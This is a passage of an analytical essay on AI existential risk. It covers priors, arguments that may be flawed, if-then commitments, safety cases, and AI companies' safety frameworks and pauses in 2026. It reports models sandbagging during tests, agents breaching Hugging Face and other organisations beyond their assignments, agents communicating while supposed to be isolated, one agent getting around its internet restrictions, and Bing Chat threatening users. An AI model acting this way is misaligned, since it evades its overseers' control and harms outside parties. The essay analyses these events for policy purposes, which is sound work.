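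Bostrom illustrates strong preventive policing with a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to AI systems, which alert a human officer if someone seems to be preparing an attack. He says the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

The politics would be much harder than the technology. A single country that refused to take part could become the place where someone builds the weapon. Bostrom points out that both superpowers acknowledged the danger of nuclear war for decades but achieved only limited disarmament. He also thinks governments can't safely wait for a specific threat, because a surveillance system would take years to build, whereas a blogger might explain how to misuse a new biology paper within a week of its publication. He suggests that governments could build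 the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he accepts that even an idle system would make oppression more likely.

A dictator could use the tags to find every dissident before a rebellion began. And if a bad ideology took over a world government, no other country would remain to show people a better way to live.

Ord estimates the existential risk from unforeseen technologies at 1 in 30, which sets a rough limit on how much risk of tyranny would be acceptable to prevent it. If total surveillance removed all of that risk, it would have to add less than 3.3 percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny to reduce existential risk overall. If it removed half, the limit would be about 1.7 points. Nobody can confidently say that a worldwide surveillance state would stay below either limit. Narrower measures don't have to pass this test. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few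 closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that private buyers wouldn't need their own synthesis machines.

Readers disagree about whether Bostrom is recommending the surveillance state. In a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay, its author says that Bostrom explicitly advocates it, while a commenter thinks Bostrom and the essay don't really disagree. Bostrom says civilisation *would need* such a system to deal with every black ball, but he declines to judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. A reader could accept his analysis and still prefer the risk of going without the system.

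### Does ignorance favour going ahead?

The economist Tyler Cowen draws nearly the opposite lesson from the unpredictability of technology. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argues that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea what it would bring. He says it helped produce the scientific revolution, and arguably the wars of religion and Hitler's writings, but that anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. Cowen thinks the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including the one where everyone dies.

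He also thinks arguments about the future become more biased towards doom the longer they go on, because it is much easier to describe how a civilisation might end than how all the parts of a new one would fit together.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, describes the "safe uncertainty fallacy" as arguing that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless just because they didn't know what to expect.

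Alexander argues that counting possible outcomes does not show that a dangerous one is unlikely. Someone could list a hundred things that aliens might want, such as converts, uranium or a colony on Venus, and say that killing everyone is only one possibility in a hundred. This treats every item as equally likely, and adding more harmless items would make the danger look as small as they liked. Alexander himself put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, so he thought AI would probably be fine, but he objected to reaching that conclusion from ignorance.

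Alexander is right about the fallacy, but Cowen has a better argument that doesn't depend on it. Cowen says the long stability most Americans have known is ending anyway, so people can't choose to keep things as they are. In his view, they face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and AI might at least bring enormous benefits and help with other existential risks. He adds that China may build it first if Americans wait, and he sees no realistic prospect of international cooperation.

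This is a comparison between two uncertain futures. The starship example doesn't settle it, because nobody has to choose between that starship and another. In *Open Thread 270*, Alexander says that Cowen replied to his criticism and that they then argued partly about whether Alexander had misread the original essay.

One weakness of Cowen's comparison is that he isn't agnostic about the benefits. He expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad and thinks it could extend American power. If nobody can foresee the results of a radical technology, he can't foresee these benefits either. Another weakness is that printing couldn't have killed everyone, so people had centuries to deal with the harm it did.

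Uncertainty alone favours waiting if people can learn something useful in the meantime and can't undo a mistake, but it gives no reason to wait if others will go ahead regardless. The stronger case for going ahead therefore depends a good deal on Cowen's pessimism about cooperation. The United States and China now have a dialogue on AI but no agreed limits on building it, so events haven't yet proved him wrong. Cowen doesn't oppose safety research, and says he has funded some. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he complains that people who fear AI haven't made a convincing enough case and are too willing to give the state more power.

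### What would a neutral starting point need?

Both sides want to begin from a neutral prior, meaning a probability that favours neither side before anyone looks at the particular evidence. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* says that estimates of the threat from technology should start from zero, because humans have never gone extinct. But an estimate can't start at exactly zero, because under the standard rule for updating on evidence, a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

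A more careful version adds half a disaster and half a non-disaster to the record. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, so the estimated chance of extinction in the next century is 0.5/3,001, or about 1 in 6,000. This is a sensible starting point for asteroids and volcanoes, but it is of little use for superintelligence, which did not exist in any of those centuries.

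Alexander gives his own example of reference-class tennis. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But about a dozen times, he says, a more intelligent species of human has arisen from an earlier one and wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. The biological claim is doubtful, since *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have lived alongside each other for hundreds of thousands of years, but he doesn't rely on that claim.

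He also says that someone who is totally ignorant about a statement should give it a 50% chance. As with the list of alien motives, the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. If they are "AI kills everyone" and "it doesn't", the risk is 50%. If they are "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little", an equal split gives 33%. A neutral starting point would have to give the same answer for every division, and nobody has found one that does this for AI. Forecasters do know something about AI, though, so they can argue about evidence instead.

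### When the argument itself may be wrong

Scientists have sometimes been confident in a calculation that left out something important. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it wouldn't, and they were right. In 1954, American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb wouldn't contribute. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

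Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out a way to allow for such mistakes. They were interested in arguments that some disaster, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth, is extremely unlikely. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The chance of disaster is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

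Suppose someone argues that good institutions would leave only a 0.1% risk from AI. You are 90% confident in the argument, and you would put the risk at 20% if it were wrong. Your overall estimate is then 0.1% × 0.9 + 20% × 0.1, or about 2.1%, which is about 21 times the figure in the argument. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

If a more optimistic argument put the risk at 0.01% and your confidence in it stayed the same, the total would still be about 2%. But if independent experts checked the original argument and raised your confidence in it to 99%, the total would fall to 0.3%. When an argument gives a tiny probability, looking for mistakes in it is usually more useful than trying to make the probability even smaller.

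The hardest number to choose is the risk if the argument is flawed. A bad argument for safety doesn't show that something is dangerous, so this number should be the risk you would have estimated without the argument. Someone who would have accepted the median superforecaster's 0.38% would get a total of about 0.13%, not 2.1%. Forecasters can use the formula to find where they disagree, but it can't settle the disagreement.

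The same adjustment applies to confident predictions of doom, because arguments for doom can overlook things just as arguments for safety can. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 99%, and we again have 90% confidence in the argument and use an estimate of 20% if it is wrong. The total risk is then about 91%. The chance of survival has risen from 1% to almost 9%, which is still frightening but makes efforts to survive look much more worthwhile.

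The achievable reduction is proportionally less sensitive to such mistakes than the residual risk. Suppose the first argument claims that institutions would lower the risk from 20% to 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that it is flawed and they would achieve nothing. The expected residual risk is then about 2.1%, and the expected reduction is 17.9 percentage points instead of 19.9. Allowing for a flaw makes the residual risk 21 times as high but the reduction only a tenth smaller.

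### Surprises that help

Unforeseen technologies can also make people safer. When Covid-19 appeared, experts expected a vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within a year. Ord says it wasn't clear beforehand that this was possible.

He is also hopeful about defences that don't require anyone to foresee the threat. Laboratories can now read all the genetic material in a sample of waste water and look for an unfamiliar sequence that is becoming more common, which could reveal a new virus before anyone falls ill. Filters and ultraviolet light can remove germs from the air whether or not scientists have identified them. Neither defence involves watching what people do, so protection against pandemics, at least, may be much less oppressive than the freedom tag.

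AI has surprised people in both reassuring and worrying ways. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the leading systems learned to win games and had no information about human values. Language models then learned from a huge amount of human writing, much of it about how people treat and judge one another. Ord thought that since AI now had plenty of information about ethics, the main problem was getting it to care. He also noted that language models weren't inherently agents, so the takeover scenario in his book didn't directly apply to them. But he expected that people would be able to make them into agents. Companies have since done so, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that the original design now offers little reassurance.

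Estimates should not assume that helpful and harmful surprises cancel out. A defence has to arrive in time and reach the people who need it, while a single use of a black ball might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom therefore recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, even if people will eventually invent all of them. People could not do this if every technology came as a complete surprise, so he modifies his urn metaphor to let them feel a ball's texture before they draw it. For instance, they could suspect that an easier method of enriching uranium was dangerous before anyone had perfected it.

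### Widening the range or moving the centre

A forecaster who thinks unknown factors could push the risk either way, with no idea which is more likely, should widen the range but keep the central estimate the same. The central estimate should move when the possible errors are lopsided. An estimate of 0.1% can be too high by at most 0.1 percentage points, but it could be far too low, so a forecaster who doubts it should usually raise it. An estimate of 99% should come down for the same reason. An estimate of 20% needn't move if the forecaster would also have estimated 20% without the argument behind it.

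If a government must make a decision only once, only the average estimate of the risk matters. If the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the government should act as though it were 10%. The range matters more if the government can wait for research, because learning which figure is right might change its decision.

Widening a range can also move the average. Ord's factor of three means that the risk from unforeseen dangers might be 1.1%, 3.3% or 10%. If the three figures are equally likely, their average is 4.8%, well above the middle figure, because tripling a risk adds more than dividing it by three subtracts.

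Ord's climate example shows the same effect in reverse. When scientists narrowed the likely range of warming, its midpoint rose from 3°C to 3.25°C. Existential risk still fell, because much of it had come from a roughly 1 in 6 chance that warming would exceed 4.5°C.

Forecasters also need to avoid counting the same surprise twice. Lifland's 28% for the verified slowdown already averages over good and bad ways of carrying it out, so raising it because regulators might be incompetent probably counts that danger again. It could still be raised to allow for a type of failure that nobody on his team has imagined, though the size of that increase is hard to estimate.

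## How can institutions act before a capability is demonstrated?

A government that puts the risk from AI at between 5% and 15% still has to decide what to do this year. It may want better evidence, but controlling AI could be much harder by the time the evidence arrives.

David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. When a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers often cite this dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work, which includes several remedies. For example, he recommended keeping several technologies available so that society doesn't depend on any one, and preferring many small units to a few enormous ones.

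The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small number of models now support services in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to all of these services. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait.

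Rules based on training compute show how an early rule can go wrong. Some governments impose extra duties on models that took a lot of computation to train, but developers have since found that models can also improve by using more computation while they answer. A rule that measures only training compute could miss some of the most capable systems.

Governments can prepare to act before they choose a rule. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, lists what they need to control a technology: technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. They can build the first three before they know which AI capability will be dangerous, but political support is harder to build in advance.

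### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular protective step once AI reaches a particular capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). It has five steps:

1. Name a dangerous capability. Karnofsky's example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, and suggests that a success rate above 10% would count as dangerous.
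2. Choose a test. Nobody can safely run the real experiment, so testers set the model an easier task, such as answering expert questions. A model that fails the easier task is probably far from the dangerous capability.
3. Set a threshold with a margin, so that the developer acts when the capability seems near, before anyone is sure that it is present.
4. Prepare the safeguards. In this example, users must be unable to get the dangerous advice, and terrorists must be unable to steal the model's weights.
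5. Act when a model reaches the threshold. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer pauses, and does not release or even store a model that has the capability.

People who disagree about whether a capability will arrive can make the same promise to adopt serious safeguards if tests find it. Those who expect the capability next year will expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than the tests.

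But the safeguards take time to build, so somebody has to pay for them before any model has the capability. Here the sceptic and the worrier disagree again, because a strict rule against arguing from undemonstrated capabilities would also rule out this spending.

The tests may also miss the capability. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have performed worse in experiments when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. A model may do badly because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely.

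### When the trigger comes too late

Suppose AI becomes dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take a human expert 32 hours. Today's best model can do 4-hour tasks, the length doubles every four months, and the safeguard takes nine months to build. (All these numbers are invented.)

The model will reach 32 hours in a year, so work on the safeguard must start within three months, when the model can do tasks of about 6.7 hours. In general:

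latest safe trigger = dangerous level × (1/2)^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

If a company waited to start work on its safeguard until the model could do 16-hour tasks, half the dangerous level, it would have four months left and would finish the safeguard five months late.

| Time for task length to double | Latest safe trigger |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 14.7 hours |
| 4 months | 6.7 hours |
| 2 months | 1.4 hours |

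In the last row, the company is already too late, since today's model can do 4-hour tasks. If the company tests only every three months, a model might pass the trigger just after a test, so the company should allow twelve months instead of nine. In the four-month case, this lowers the trigger to 4 hours, which today's model already meets, so work has to start today.

If help from AI nearly doubles the pace of progress, as METR found at Anthropic, then companies that set their triggers for the earlier pace will have only about half the preparation time they planned.

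An institution could set a very low trigger to be safe, but it would then restrict many harmless models. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage a rule's credibility and create pressure to relax the rule, while missed alarms let harm build up.

A pause largely solves the timing problem. If the safeguard is five months late, the company waits five months, which costs it money but doesn't put the public in danger. The promise to pause is therefore the most important part of an if-then commitment, because without it the company may learn that a danger is close and carry on anyway.

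Even with a pause, companies have to forecast capabilities to know when to start preparing. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, say that Google DeepMind can time its work on safeguards by forecasting when models will reach each threshold. They plan for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next few steps of scaling, and leave new risks from superintelligence for later. This is a sensible compromise between ignoring undemonstrated capabilities and preparing for every imaginable one. But it depends on AI improving fairly smoothly, and would fail if one training run produced a much more capable system than anyone expected.

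### Making developers prove that AI is safe

A precautionary rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose tests leave a 5% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. The developer could release the model under an if-then commitment that requires clear evidence of danger, but would have to wait under a precautionary rule that allows at most a 1% chance.

Developers can try to meet this burden with a safety case (an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe). Shah and colleagues describe two kinds. In the first, the developer argues that the model is too weak to cause severe harm. This argument is simple but stops working once models become capable enough. In the second, the developer accepts that the model could be dangerous but argues that its safeguards will hold, because a red team (experts who play attackers) failed to get past them. The developer should give the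 red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, since real attackers may try much harder.

Red teams can measure the effort it takes to defeat a safeguard, but researchers don't yet know how to turn that into an estimate of overall risk. Bengio and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits on risk, while AI companies' frameworks typically don't. There is also no established way to check a company's judgement that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

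Precaution can go too far. Nobody can prove that a system will never cause harm, so a regulator that required such proof could block every system, including AI that would help defend against other AI. Good safety cases might also be so expensive that only the richest companies could compete.

Some companies already combine if-then commitments with precaution. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a capability threshold.

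### Preparing for harm from any source

Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. A hospital can require a second form of identification to keep hackers out, isolate infected computers so the rest keep working, and restore its records from offline backups. These measures help whether the attacker is a criminal, a government or a misaligned AI system, so the hospital doesn't need to predict which it will face.

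An institution preparing before a capability is demonstrated still needs to know which services it depends on. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because road and rail problems kept staff from getting to work. Bengio and colleagues use this example to show why different services need to plan together. They found little evidence about how well resilience measures work against AI, and they consider known spending on such measures small compared with investment in AI.

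Resilience could stop a smaller disaster from growing into an existential catastrophe, though it can't undo one. That matters in Carlsmith's argument, where AI systems do enormous damage before they disempower nearly everyone. Resilience would help much less against a superintelligence that could plan around the backups.

Some measures both prevent harm and prepare for surprises. Karnofsky points out that protecting model weights from theft helps against many threats, probably including some that nobody has thought of yet.

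### How much evidence should policy require?

Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued in 2024 that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before committing heavily to a policy. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, made a similar argument that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. The investor Martin Casado would wait to regulate AI until people understand how its risks differ from those of existing computer systems.

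There is a good case for waiting to legislate, because a bad law can be hard to repeal and companies may spend years obeying a rule that measures the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about legitimacy also supports waiting.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure. A good safety record can be misleading too, since the space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before the disaster on its tenth.

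Casper and colleagues compare some calls for evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They say five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that their article didn't disclose. A note later added to the article says several authors had unlisted affiliations but doesn't name them.

Their most important point is that requiring too much evidence before acting can stop governments from collecting it. If a government won't require companies to report accidents until it has good data on accidents, it may never get the data. They therefore think governments should start with rules that help people discover and study risks, and they list 15 goals for such rules.

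This argument is convincing for measures that impose little burden, such as incident reporting, but less so for a decade-long halt. The tobacco comparison is a reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more research. But by 1965 scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani's group applied its high standard of evidence to policies that commit governments heavily. It also supported incident reporting and red-teaming, though it didn't say what regulators should do about them. The main remaining disagreement is about how much evidence should be required to justify expensive rules.

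### What happened to the companies' rules in 2026

Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that developers should release their risk rules early and improve them with experience, as they do with AI products. Many companies have taken roughly this approach. Twelve published or updated their safety frameworks in 2025, and events in 2026 tested some of these frameworks.

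OpenAI's framework has a "High" level for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" level for models that could create new ones. In February, OpenAI took the precaution of treating its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking ability, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 7 August, it said it couldn't rule out that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls.

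OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

OpenAI acted on suspicion both times, which usefully put protections in place before anyone had proved they were necessary. But the two designations were only seven months apart. If OpenAI had needed the nine-month safeguard from the invented example and had started work in February, it wouldn't have finished in time. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. In the version of its framework that Bengio and colleagues describe, it must halt development of a Critical model until its safeguards meet the required standard.

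A threshold for hacking ability also gives little indication of what a model will do without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with its hacking safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

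In July, OpenAI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't find that its own agents were probably responsible until the 20th, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An if-then commitment can't help until a company notices what its systems are doing. The harm happened during a test, so developers need some safeguards before they start testing, when they don't yet know how dangerous a model is.

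Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

About three weeks after that run began, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected training and said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

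OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is the clearest case of a company acting on test results before releasing a model. The decision followed a summer of incidents, though, which probably made OpenAI take a bad result more seriously.

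On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. It then halted external tests of hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that some AI incidents may continue even though established practices could prevent them. A misconfigured test sounds like that kind of problem, and fixing it doesn't require a breakthrough in alignment.

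Harm led to broader pauses than suspicion had, probably because nobody could dismiss the danger as hypothetical. These companies could learn from their mistakes because the damage was limited. Waiting for harm would be a bad policy for a capability whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

### Promises by one company and promises by all

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

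The change is understandable, since a company that pauses alone risks falling behind its competitors. Karnofsky had suggested in 2024 that early commitments could include an escape clause for this situation.

But escape clauses can release every company from its promise at once. Suppose three companies each promise to pause at a dangerous threshold only if they lead by at least three months. If the leader is two months ahead, none of them has to pause, even if all three would prefer to pause together. The exception is most likely to apply in a close race, when a pause may be most needed.

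Anthropic paused some work six months after dropping its pledge, so a company may stop voluntarily without one. However, the August pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were partial and lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence of whether either company would give up its position in the race for a year.

Companies can also change their promises as the danger gets closer. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, imagines a promise someone might have made in 2020 to pause if AI showed signs of deceiving people or pretending to be aligned. It argues that models have now done or nearly done these things, so companies should pause. The warning about shifting standards is fair, but a condition set in 2020 might have been badly chosen. A model that deceives people in a laboratory experiment may be nowhere near able to take over. Companies should be able to correct a bad condition, but they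 have an interest in deciding that an inconvenient one is bad. Requiring an outside body to approve changes would make it harder for them to drop a condition just because it is inconvenient.

A shared promise isn't necessarily stronger than one company's own. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, agreed in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds for severe risks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company could set its own thresholds, and nobody could enforce the promise. The promise didn't stop Anthropic from rewriting its policy. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments that found companies had kept them unevenly.

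California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act go further by requiring some disclosure, which neither the White House accord nor the US–China dialogue does. Outsiders can then compare a company's conduct with its published policy, but they still can't force the company to choose a cautious threshold.

In November, Amodei asked Congress for a wait of 60 to 90 days that would bind his rivals too. Unusually, the wait doesn't depend on a test, so it couldn't be avoided by a model hiding its abilities or a company interpreting a result generously. But a fixed wait gives harmless and dangerous models the same time, and 90 days would be far too short for a safeguard that takes nine months. The wait would work best if the government could extend it when safeguards aren't ready.

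Mengesha proposes a public registry of if-then plans. Independent experts would write scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biological laboratories. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating how they would respond, what would trigger the response and what resources they had set aside. They might also put up a bond and lose it if they failed to act.

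The registry could help with the escape-clause problem, because each company would know in advance whether its rivals planned to pause. But a national registry couldn't compel foreign companies to file, and a company that expected to build superintelligence first might be willing to forfeit its bond.
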